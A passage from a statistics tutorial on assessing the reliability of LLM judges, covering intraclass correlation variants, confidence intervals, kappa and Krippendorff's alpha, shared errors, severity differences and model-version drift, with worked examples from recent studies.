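item variance = (MSI − MSE) / k = 3.14

judge variance = (MSJ − MSE) / n = 1.42

residual variance = MSE = 0.13

The residual variance combines repeat noise with real disagreement about particular answers, such as when one model deducts more points than the others for a missing drug interaction. A researcher with only one score per judge and item can't separate the two, but one who has already measured repeat noise can subtract its variance. If the residual variance is 1.00 and the noise has an SD of 0.60 points, then 0.36 of the variance is noise and 0.64 is disagreement that more repeats won't remove.

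### Three coefficients from one table

Every ICC is the item variance divided by the item variance plus some kind of error. For consistency, the error is only the residual. For absolute agreement, it also includes differences in severity. In terms of the mean squares:

single-judge consistency = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) MSE)

single-judge agreement = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (k − 1) MSE + (k / n)(MSJ − MSE))

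average-of-k agreement = (MSI − MSE) / (MSI + (MSJ − MSE) / n)

All three formulas have the same numerator, 9.567 − 0.133 = 9.433. The denominators are 9.833, 14.100 and 10.989, so the results are 0.96, 0.67 and 0.86. You can use the table to test a script that does this calculation.

Two naming systems are in use for these coefficients, one from Shrout and Fleiss (1979) and the other from McGraw and Wong (1996). Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, prefer McGraw and Wong's because it includes a letter showing whether the coefficient measures consistency (C) or agreement (A).

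| What it describes | Shrout and Fleiss | McGraw and Wong | Worked table |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, ignoring severity | ICC(3,1) | ICC(C,1) | 0.96 |
| One judge, counting severity as error | ICC(2,1) | ICC(A,1) | 0.67 |
| Average of k judges, ignoring severity | ICC(3,k) | ICC(C,k) | 0.99 |
| Average of k judges, counting severity as error | ICC(2,k) | ICC(A,k) | 0.86 |

In both systems, the last position gives the number of judges whose scores are averaged. ICC(2,3) is therefore the agreement version for the mean of three judges, and is a different coefficient from ICC(3,1).

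The right version of the ICC depends on how the study will use the scores. If one judge scores everything and the study only compares items, the consistency version is enough. Judge C's leniency raises the scores of chatbots A and B equally, so it can't change which one scores higher.

Single-judge agreement is the right choice when a score has to mean the same thing whichever model gave it, such as when the researcher splits 10,000 answers between three models to save time, or has to replace a model halfway through because the provider retired it. It is also the right choice when the researcher wants to claim that the answers average at least 6 for accuracy, because that could be true with C as the judge and false with B.

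The average-of-three figure applies only if all three models score every answer in the main study and the researcher uses the mean of their scores. A common mistake is to test three models, report 0.86, and then use only the cheapest one. The figure for a single judge is 0.67, or 0.96 if the study only compares scores.

It also helps to give the error in points. For a judge picked at random from the three, the SD of the error is √(1.42 + 0.13), or about 1.25 points. Without the differences in severity between judges, it is 0.37 points.

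Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both consistency and agreement instead of choosing one in advance. If the two are nearly equal, the judges are about equally severe. If consistency is clearly higher, both belong in the report. An F test can check whether the judges differ in severity by more than chance would explain. Here MSJ / MSE is 65, which is above the threshold of about 4.1 for significance at the 5% level with 2 and 10 degrees of freedom.

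### When a judge ranks well but scores too high

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports both versions of the ICC. Nine language models replied to 1,000 people seeking mental health support. Four LLM judges and a group of experts with psychiatric training then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes. The ICCs compare each LLM judge with the experts rather than with the other judges, but the formulas are the same.

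For guidance and informativeness, consistency was between 0.85 and 0.95, while agreement ranged from 0.48 to 0.92. GPT-4o's guidance scores had a consistency of 0.85 but an agreement of only 0.48, because they averaged 0.77 points higher than the experts'. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's informativeness scores averaged just 0.10 points lower than the experts', and both of its ICCs were 0.915. GPT-4o could therefore help someone compare chatbots on guidance, but it would rate all of them higher than the experts did.

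Agreement can be slightly higher than consistency, as it was for Claude's relevance scores (0.743 and 0.730). This happens when the judges' averages are so close that MSJ is smaller than MSE, which makes the estimated judge variance negative. A negative estimate means the data show no difference in severity between the judges.

Badawi and colleagues averaged each system's scores over the conversations before calculating these ICCs, so the ICCs measure agreement about systems rather than individual replies. Each one comes from a table with only nine rows, and most of the disagreement about individual replies had already averaged out. They also report a mean squared error of 0.83 for Claude's informativeness scores, which implies a typical gap of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Because the averages match so closely, an error that large can only come from individual replies. The ICC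 of 0.915 is therefore weak evidence that the informativeness score for any one reply is reliable.

They also incorrectly describe consistency as unaffected by "affine shifts", which would include one judge using a narrower range of scores than another. It stays the same only when a constant is added to all of a judge's scores. If one judge scores four answers 2, 4, 6 and 8 and another scores them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the order is identical and the ordinary correlation is 1, but consistency is 0.80. Consistency can therefore be low because one judge avoids the ends of the scale. Comparing the judges' standard deviations, as well as their means, will show this.

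### Averaging across judges

The mean of several judges is more reliable than one judge's score because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much:

reliability of the mean of k judges = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the single-judge ICC. For the worked table, 3 × 0.67 / (1 + 2 × 0.67) gives the same 0.86 as before. The formula also works in reverse, which is more useful for reading other people's results:

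r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

R is the published intraclass correlation for the mean of the raters' scores. For example, Tang and colleagues reported 0.92 for four physics instructors and GPT-4o together, which corresponds to about 0.70 for a single rater.

Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, used three LLM judges to assess analogies and blends of unrelated concepts that other models had invented. The judges assessed each of 1,023 responses on five qualities, such as whether the new concept was coherent. ICC(2,3), which measures the reliability of the three judges' mean score, ranged from 0.48 to 0.67 across the qualities. This is the correct version because the benchmark uses that mean, but it's easy to mistake for the agreement between individual models, which was only about 0.24 to 0.40. Raising the mean's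 reliability to 0.80 would require about six similar judges for the quality with the highest ICC and 13 for the one with the lowest.

A comparison with one human rater also suggests that the judges' disagreements matter. One of the researchers made 150 decisions on 60 of the items without seeing the judges' verdicts. This rater agreed with the panel's majority on 66% of all the decisions and on 75% of the 96 where the panel was unanimous, which implies agreement on only about half of the other 54. Most of these decisions were yes or no, so when the panel was split, its majority verdict predicted the rater's answer hardly better than chance.

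Some papers don't say which version of the ICC they report. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs and 12 graduate students score 150 items from six benchmarks, on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. They give formulas for both single-judge and average agreement, but don't say which kind of agreement the two panels' ICCs measure. On the 0 to 5 scale, the LLM panel's ICC was 0.94 across all items, but only 0.63 for answers to open-ended questions and 0.57 for news summaries. Part of that drop is due to the range of items in each set, which the next section covers.

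If 0.57 is the ICC for the average of six judges, the ICC for one judge is 0.18. If 0.57 is for one judge, the ICC for the average of six is 0.89. The first reading seems more likely, because the students' ICC for the same summaries was 0.93, and individual students are unlikely to agree that closely about how good a summary is.

On that reading, comparing the panels also favors the students, because averaging 12 raters raises the ICC more than averaging six. For questions that test whether answers repeat common misconceptions, the students' ICC was 0.88 and the LLMs' was 0.82, but the single-rater figures are about 0.38 for the students and 0.43 for the LLMs. For the summaries, the students' single-rater figure is still much higher, at 0.53 compared with 0.18 for the LLMs.

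Li, Zhao and colleagues mainly recommend a scale of 0 to 5, because agreement between the LLMs' mean and the students' mean was highest there. The ICCs were 0.853 for that scale, 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10. The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 150 items, an interval for the first figure would run from roughly 0.80 to 0.89, so the evidence for preferring one scale is fairly weak.

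They also used the ICC to compare scales for a single model, with a column for each scale instead of each judge. After converting the scores to a common range, agreement across the three scales on open-ended answers was 0.87 for Llama 3.3 70B but 0.48 for a small Mistral model. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so some of this disagreement is probably random variation between runs.

Adding judges reduces only the errors they don't share. If all 13 models overrate long answers, their mean score will too (the next section covers shared errors). Repeating requests to one model helps even less, because it doesn't change how harshly that model scores or which answers it scores differently from the others.

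### Fixed judges, random judges and confidence intervals

Statistical software often makes the user choose between random judges and fixed judges. Judges are random if they are a sample from a larger population that the researcher wants to draw conclusions about, and fixed if the researcher cares only about those particular judges. Liljequist and colleagues show that the formulas for absolute agreement and consistency are the same in both cases. The choice does affect what the result means and how uncertain it is.

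For consistency, the confidence interval starts from F = MSI / MSE, which is 71.75 in the worked table. Dividing F by the 97.5% point of the F distribution with 5 and 10 degrees of freedom (4.24) gives 16.9, and multiplying it by the 97.5% point with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom (6.62) gives 475. Each limit of the 95% interval is then:

(F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

with 16.9 or 475 in place of F. The interval runs from 0.84 to 0.99, which is fairly narrow for six answers.

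The formula for agreement with random judges is longer and best computed with software. For the same table, it gives an interval from about 0.05 to 0.94. Scoring 200 answers would hardly narrow this interval, which would still run from roughly 0.06 to 0.88 if the three variances stayed the same. The researcher can learn very little from three judges' averages about how much severity varies among LLMs in general.

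If the judges are treated as fixed, their severity is no longer a sample from a wider population, and 200 answers would narrow the interval to about 0.62 to 0.71. This is usually the better approach for LLM judges, because a researcher who chooses GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini hasn't drawn them at random and wants to know about those three. The conclusion then can't extend to a fourth model. Li, Zhao and colleagues instead treat their six models as a sample from a broader population, which is a strong assumption for six models they picked themselves.

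A simple way to get an interval for fixed judges is to bootstrap the items. The researcher draws rows from the table at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, calculates the ICC, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. The rows should be independent, so if the items include ten answers to each question, for example, it's better to draw whole questions.

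Badawi and colleagues bootstrapped their nine systems and got some very wide intervals. For empathy, Claude's consistency with the experts was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.43 to 0.96. These intervals were wide because the ICC depends on differences between systems and there were only nine, even though each had a thousand conversations.

Scores from LLMs are cheap enough that a researcher can usually calculate the ICC between models on every item. Human scores usually cost too much to collect for every item, and an ICC between a judge and people can be far from the true value when it comes from a small random sample. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) use agreement between models to choose a better sample. They draw 20 random sets of items, pick the one whose agreement between models is closest to that for all the items, and have people score that set. Across 15 datasets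 and four measures of reliability, this reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with one random set.

### Missing scores

The two-way formulas require a score from every judge for every item, but models sometimes refuse to score an item or return something other than a score. About 3.5% of the requests in Kapetanovic and colleagues' anchoring study failed to produce a valid score. If five judges each failed that often, independently of one another, about 16% of the items would have at least one missing score.

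If a judge gives no score, the researcher can send the request again and record how often this happens. If there is still no score, the simplest solution is to drop that item for every judge. This is harmless for a few random formatting errors but not for refusals. If a model refuses to score answers about overdoses, dropping them removes the items for which safety scores matter most, so the researcher should report which items are missing. Another option is a mixed-effects model, which can estimate the same three variances from an incomplete table but can't recover the scores a judge would have given to items it systematically refuses.

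If different judges score different items by design, severity is hard to separate from the residual. *One-way* ICCs, which Shrout and Fleiss call ICC(1,1) and ICC(1,k), treat both as error. For the worked table, the single-judge version is 0.63. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* used one-way ICCs because not every listener rated every clip, and reported 0.751 for one listener and 0.99 for the average. With LLM judges, you can usually avoid the problem by having every model score every item, which is cheap enough in most cases.

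### Verbal labels

Many researchers describe an ICC with a word such as "good", but two widely used sets of labels conflict, one from a 2016 guideline by Koo and Li and the other from a 1994 article by Cicchetti.

| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | poor | poor |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | poor | fair |
| 0.50 to 0.59 | moderate | fair |
| 0.60 to 0.74 | moderate | good |
| 0.75 to 0.89 | good | excellent |
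| 0.90 and above | excellent | excellent |

The single-judge agreement of 0.67 in the worked table is moderate by Koo and Li's cut-offs and good by Cicchetti's. Schapiro and colleagues use Cicchetti's labels and call their panel's reliability fair to good, but it would be poor to moderate by Koo and Li's. The speech study attributes Cicchetti's cut-offs to Koo and Li, then calls its result of 0.751 "good", which fits Koo and Li's actual cut-offs but not the ones it lists.

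Badawi and colleagues add a third system, in which the label depends on the width of the confidence interval. They therefore rate GPT-4o's guidance scores as having "good reliability", although the agreement is only 0.48, which Koo and Li would call poor. A narrow interval means that the estimate is precise, but the judge can still be unreliable.

Koo and Li's guideline is more useful for its advice on reporting. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, which uses the guideline to assess clinical studies, says a paper should report the ICC with its confidence interval, the model (such as two-way random), whether the figure is for one rater or an average, and whether it measures consistency or agreement. With those details, a reader can do the conversions above and doesn't need the label. If a label is unavoidable, it's better to label both ends of the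 interval. Claude's consistency for empathy would then be "poor to excellent", which accurately reflects how little can be learned from nine systems. A later section discusses how high the ICC needs to be for a particular study.

### When another coefficient fits better

An ICC treats scores as quantities, so the gap between 3 and 4 has to mean about the same as the gap between 8 and 9. This is a reasonable approximation for a scale from 1 to 10, but it makes no sense for unordered categories such as "wrong dose", "missing warning" and "no error".

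If two judges use a few ordered labels, such as "unsafe", "unclear" and "safe", weighted kappa is a good choice. It corrects for chance and counts large disagreements as worse than small ones. A two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement with linear weights, and four times as much with quadratic weights. With quadratic weights and a reasonable number of items, weighted kappa is almost the same as the ICC for single-judge agreement. *Development and psychometric evaluation of an instrument measuring ambulance nurses’ adherence* used linear weighted kappa for answers to individual questions and an ICC for whole scales.

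Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of judges and with missing scores, and the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two ratings. For the worked table, alpha is 0.60, close to the one-way ICC, if the distance is the squared difference in points. If the scores are treated as unordered labels, a 7 and an 8 count as complete disagreement, and alpha falls to −0.01. That would suggest that the judges agree no more than expected by chance, although they rank the answers almost identically.

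Alpha counts differences in severity as disagreement, so comparing it with a rank correlation helps to explain a low value. In the worked table, the average rank correlation between two judges is 0.97 while alpha is 0.60, so severity causes most of the disagreement. By contrast, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found almost the same values for both statistics. Three judges from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral scored 200 outputs on each of several measures, such as faithfulness to the source. Alpha ranged from 0.42 to 0.68, and the average rank correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. Adjusting for severity would therefore have helped little, because the judges disagreed about which outputs were better.

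Dalerci and colleagues read some of the outputs on which the judges disagreed most. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer as unfaithful unless the source stated the causal link explicitly, even when the answer matched the reference exactly. Llama accepted answers that could be inferred from the source. Both definitions of faithfulness are defensible, and it would make sense to choose one in the rubric before adding more judges.

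They also checked whether noise in each judge's repeated scores could explain the disagreement. On a scale from 0 to 1, the SD of one judge's repeated scores for an output was 0.04 to 0.05, while the SD across the three judges was 0.10 to 0.22. They describe the variance between judges as two to four times larger, but this is the ratio of the SDs. The variance was about 5 to 17 times larger, so noise in repeated scores explains only a small part of the disagreement.

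*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with categories instead of scores. Its benchmark, VERA-MH, tests how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Four LLM judges rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety as "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Alpha was between 0.92 and 0.98 across five runs of the same judge, but 0.78 between the four judges, about the same as the 0.77 among the clinicians who rated the conversations.

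This version of alpha treats the ratings as unordered, so a disagreement between best practice and suboptimal counts as much as one between best practice and harmful. The rubric could also have inflated the figure, because a judge that rates a conversation as having no risk automatically rates the other four aspects "not relevant". Two judges that both find no risk therefore agree on all five aspects. Bentley and colleagues repeated the analysis with an ordered version of alpha, and again without the automatic ratings. The results stayed between 0.76 and 0.81.

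GPT-4o's agreement with itself across runs was 0.98, so running it again would barely change the scores. Switching to another model would change them more, by an amount that depends on the model. Alpha was 0.87 between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.78 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. A panel of only GPT-4o and Claude would have looked considerably more reliable than the panel of four.

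## What moves the correlation besides the quality of the judging

Two studies with equally good judges can report very different ICCs, because the coefficient also depends on how much the items differ, whether the models make the same mistakes, how far apart their average scores are, and which version of each model scored the items. The ICC can therefore be low even when the judges are good, or high because they are all wrong in the same way.

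### Items of similar quality

Suppose several equally severe models score the health chatbot's replies for accuracy, and their errors have a variance of 0.5. If the replies range from dangerous to excellent, the item variance might be 2, which gives an ICC of 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.80. If a later study covers only replies from two strong chatbots, the item variance might be 0.5, and the ICC falls to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. The typical error is about 0.7 points in both studies.

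Psychometricians call this range restriction. It probably lowered Yagubyan's ICCs, since nearly all the answers in that study scored above 9.

Pooling different kinds of items raises the ICC even when the judging is no better. This probably explains part of the gap between Li, Zhao and colleagues' ICCs for all their benchmarks together and for news summaries alone. If items within each benchmark have a variance of 0.5, and the benchmarks' averages have a variance of 1.5, an ICC of 0.50 within every benchmark becomes 0.80 for the pooled items. A researcher who compares chatbots on health questions therefore needs the ICC for health questions alone.

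In an extreme case from *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, an LLM judge and a person scored ten AI-written research reviews section by section, and the judge gave all ten titles full marks. The study reports no ICC for the titles. The formula gives 0 if the person's scores varied. If they didn't, the ICC is undefined (0 divided by 0), even if both raters gave every title full marks and so agreed perfectly.

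A low ICC doesn't always undermine a comparison between systems. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, the mean of three raters' scores for how personal the answers were had an ICC of only 0.45. But when analysed separately, each rater's scores put the three chatbots in the same order on that quality in English.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how far the choice of items can move a reliability coefficient. Zhu built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, with a checklist of ten claims for each question, and so knew which claims each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each answer contained each claim. On the 180 answers with usable output, it got 4.7% of the verdicts wrong, nearly always by accepting a claim that wasn't there.

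Zhu calculated KR-20, a measure of how well the parts of a test agree with each other. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free labels. A judge that never makes a mistake would therefore get 0.523, so the judge's 0.522 shouldn't be read as its reliability.

KR-20 is essentially the average-of-k consistency ICC with checklist claims instead of judges as the columns of the table. It is high when answers that contain one claim tend to contain the others. Zhu's answers showed little of this pattern. The average correlation between claims was 0.098, for which the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.52 with ten claims.

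The near-perfect match is partly luck. Errors scattered at random would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in the same answers and questions, which raised it again. Zhu's simulations are stronger evidence that KR-20 depends on the answers being scored as well as on the judge. With the error rate fixed at 4.7%, KR-20 rose from 0.01 to 0.68 as the simulated answers varied more widely in how many claims they contained. A judge with a 20% error rate had almost the same KR-20 as one with a 10% error rate (0.46 and 0.45) when it scored a more varied set of answers.

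KR-20 and an ICC between models both compare the variance between items with a total that includes it, so both depend on how much the items vary. Zhu makes this criticism of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, which takes a marginal reliability below 0.70 as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". A capable model could fall below 0.70 because the texts were all about equally good. Another of Zhu's objections to KR-20 is that it comes from a single judge with a single prompt, so it can't isolate the judge's contribution. That objection doesn't apply to an ICC between models, which does vary the judge.

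The error variance carries over to a new study better than the ICC does. A researcher who has measured it in a pilot can estimate the ICC for the main study:

expected ICC = item variance in the study / (item variance in the study + error variance in the pilot)

If one judge's scores in the main study have a variance of 1.0 and the pilot's error variance was 0.5, the item variance is about 0.5 and the expected ICC is 0.50. These figures are approximate because errors tend to be larger on middling answers. The estimate is better if the pilot items resemble those in the study. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had people rate a sample chosen to widen the range of scores, which, as the paper notes, raises its figures for agreement between people and LLM judges.

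### Errors that the models share

Models can agree on a score because they all make the same error, such as overrating long replies. It helps to split each score into three parts:

score = true quality + error common to all the models + the model's own error

Error common to all the models raises or lowers every model's score for a reply by the same amount, so the ICC counts it as a difference between replies. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, the common error 1 and each model's own error 0.5. The ICC is (1 + 1) / 2.5 = 0.80, but one model's scores correlate with true quality at only 1 / √2.5 = 0.63. The table compares this case with one that has no common error.

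| Variance of true quality | Variance of common error | ICC | Correlation of one model with true quality | Correlation of the mean of five models with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The ICC is the same in both rows, and no calculation on the models' scores alone can distinguish them. Adding more models to the second panel would never raise the correlation above 0.71.

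A high ICC can make a bias more likely to mislead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist can be highest when the agreement coefficients are high. This is probably because even a small bias can produce a statistically significant result when the judge is precise. If a judge favours chatbot A's style by 0.2 points on each of 200 questions, and the score differences have an SD of 1, the bias is nearly three times its standard error. With an SD of 3, the same bias usually wouldn't produce a significant result.

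One symptom of shared error is that models agree with each other more than with people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found this on all seven of its sets of items with graded scales. For a set of chatbot replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. Three of the judges were ordinary LLMs, and the fourth was Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for the permitted answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the LLMs' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected from their usual tendencies on the same criteria.

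Part of this has other explanations. Human labels also contain errors, and among items with several raters, most of Jev's confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters also followed each benchmark's instructions, while the judges used the researchers' versions of the rubrics.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reduced the first problem by using items with 100 human labels each. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

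effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average error correlation)

For nine judges this gives an effective number of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Many items were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, but the effective number was only 2.7 even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed.

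The evidence is mixed on whether judges from the same family make more correlated errors. In Kohli's main test, errors correlated at about 0.44 for two models from one company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger gap, 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, using 21 judges to check product descriptions. However, those judges were seven models with three prompts each, so "within families" there means the same model with a different prompt.

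By Kohli's formula, three judges with SynthAVE's within-family correlation are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families to about 1.8. This fits the measured accuracies of 89.9% for one model with three prompts and 91.8% for three models with one prompt each. Repeating the same request to one model adds even less. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated verdicts from the same Qwen3 model and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the smallest Qwen model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

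Choosing models from different companies is sensible, but it removes only a small part of the error they share. A panel of models from one family will tend to have a slightly higher ICC because its models make more of the same errors, so the higher ICC is no reason to prefer that panel.

The two studies differ on whether a panel beats its best member. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the main items and its best single judge on 71.8%, but on a second set the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. SynthAVE's panel scored 95.2% and its best judge 92.1%. However, where SynthAVE's panel agreed with the original label, that label became the correct answer, so the panel was right by definition on nearly nine-tenths of the items. A human check of 400 such labels overturned only 3%, but the comparison is still biased towards the panel.

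Measured error correlations can also be too high. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés matched jobs, subtracted a human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. It was only 0.02 higher for models from the same company, which is within the margin of error. More accurate models had more similar errors.

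Both models' ratings are compared with the same human rating, so any mistake the person made appears in both differences. If the person's error and each model's own error all have a variance of 0.5, the differences will correlate at 0.50 even if the models have no error in common. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that rating résumés is subjective, so the correlation between the models' own errors is probably lower than 0.65.

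### Severity and halo

Suppose the item variance is 2, the residual variance is 0.5, and the judges' average scores have a variance of 1. Consistency is still 0.80, but absolute agreement falls to 2 / (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.57.

*LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli's audit of essay scoring, measured how large these differences are. It used 2,377 student essays, of which 977 were Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian national exam and 1,400 were in English. Twelve models each scored the Portuguese essays three times on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and 11 of them scored the English ones.

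On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's averaged 189 below. Yet the two models' scores correlated almost equally with the human scores, at 0.50 and 0.53, and the correlations for all 12 models were between 0.47 and 0.56. A researcher who chose a judge by its correlation wouldn't notice the 219-point difference between these two, which could decide whether a student passes.

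The published variances also give both ICCs for a single score from one judge. Differences between essays (including their topics) account for 14,552 of a total variance of 24,193, so the agreement ICC is 0.60. Leaving the judges' variance of 4,048 out of the total gives a consistency ICC of 0.72. Repeat noise was less than half as large as the judges' variance, so sending more requests to one model would not remove the larger differences between judges.

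Human raters can be much closer to each other in severity than models are. Two trained raters scored each set of English essays, and their averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the eleven models' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will usually have a wider range than two, but the standard deviation of the models' averages was also 8 to 15 times that of the raters'.

A judge's severity also depends on the prompt. Rewording a Portuguese rubric barely changed the order of the judges from harshest to most lenient, but rewording an English one changed it considerably. A severity correction measured with one prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

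The gap between model and human scores can also vary with the quality of the essay. The models averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays and 216 points below for the strongest fifth. Some of this is regression to the mean. Essays with very low human scores include some that got an unusually harsh rater, so a second score will tend to be higher.

To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the models with the other rater. The models still used a narrower range than people on two of the four sets, but they didn't on the third, and they used a wider range on the fourth. Subtracting the same number from all of a judge's scores won't correct this kind of severity.

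Several of the audit's predictions, all specified in advance, failed. Correcting the judges for severity didn't demonstrably change which ones agreed best with people. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest change in weighted kappa was 0.029, below the 0.107 needed to rule out chance, and the test could miss effects smaller than that threshold. The best judge also had a smaller error than a second trained rater on only one of the four English sets.

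The audit's result on halo is harder to interpret. Halo can raise the ICC by creating agreement on a criterion that the scores barely measure. If several models adjust the safety score to match their overall impression of a reply, and their impressions are similar, their safety scores will agree whether or not the reply is safe.

Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation left between criteria after adjusting statistically for an essay's overall quality and the judge's severity. It averaged 0.26 for the models on the Portuguese essays and 0.15 for trained raters on English ones. The difference just met the audit's standard for more halo in the models, but the models and raters scored different essays on different criteria.

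When the models scored the same English essays on the same criteria as the raters, the result reversed, and the models showed less halo than the raters. The models' median halo was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on the other, while the two raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second. Sunkavalli ran this check only after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved. That seems right, because the estimates depend strongly on the calibration. The audit gives no good reason to think that LLM judges have more halo than people, and it doesn't show that they have less.

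LLM judges also differ widely in severity when they score medical answers. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five LLM judges and six Rwandan clinicians score answers to health workers' questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria. GPT-5's odds of giving a higher score were 0.33 times the clinicians', and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were 5.81 times the clinicians'. At those odds, if clinicians gave at least a 4 to half of a group of answers, GPT-5 would give at least a 4 to about 25% of the group and Gemini to about 85%.

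Averaging a harsh judge with a lenient one helped only a little. Claude 4.1 Opus alone matched the clinicians on four criteria. The best weighted panel matched them on five, but Williams and colleagues chose its weights using the same human scores. A panel with equal weights matched them on only one.

The average weighted kappa was 0.53 between two LLMs, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.22 between an LLM and a clinician. The clinicians' figure is surprisingly low given that they had discussed every difference of more than one point, and the study dropped the few answers on which they couldn't resolve it. When the remaining differences are so small, a kappa of 0.32 suggests that most answers got similar scores, so range restriction probably lowers it.

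On the demographic bias criterion, nearly all the judges gave every answer full marks, while some clinicians saw problems. The judges' raw agreement was close to perfect, but an ICC between them would be near zero or impossible to calculate. Neither figure would show whether the judges were all missing the same problems.

Severity can also distort a comparison when different judges score different chatbots. Some benchmarks don't let a model judge chatbots from its own company, to prevent favouritism. Suppose three judges score one point too high, exactly right and one point too low. If the harsh one can't score chatbot A and the lenient one can't score chatbot B, A's average rises by half a point and B's falls by the same amount. A would lead by one point even if the two were equally good.

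*CompanionBench* (2026), which tests chatbots as emotional companions, found its rankings vulnerable to this problem. It estimates each judge's severity from all the scores and adjusts the rankings for it, so it doesn't have to exclude any judge. This reduces the effect of judges favouring their own company's chatbots but doesn't eliminate it, because the scores they give those chatbots stay in the data.

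### New versions of a model

A new version of a model is a new judge, even if the prompt stays the same. In all five pairs of older and newer models in Sunkavalli's audit, severity changed by more than chance would explain. Positive numbers in the second column mean the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of model | Shift in average score (scale of 0 to 1,000) | Change in weighted kappa with human scores (90% interval) |
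|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.025 to 0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.122 to 0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to 0.030 |

The direction of the change in severity wasn't predictable even within one model family, since Sonnet became more lenient and then much harsher. In four of the five pairs, agreement with people changed too, although Sunkavalli had predicted "silent drift", in which severity changes but agreement doesn't.

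The two models in each of the five pairs have different names, so the audit doesn't show how often providers change a model without renaming it. It also used a single cloud service, and some of the shifts may come from how that service runs the models. One model, Sonnet 4, became unavailable partway through the study.

A researcher who checks only the ICC between models can easily miss a change of version. A shift of 133 points out of 1,000 is about 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Suppose five equally severe models have an ICC of 0.80, with an item variance of 2 and an error variance of 0.5. If a version that is 1.2 points harsher replaces one of them halfway through the items, consistency falls only to about 0.78 and agreement to 0.76. But if the researcher uses that model's scores to compare chatbot A in the first half with chatbot B in the second, A gets an advantage of 1.2 points.

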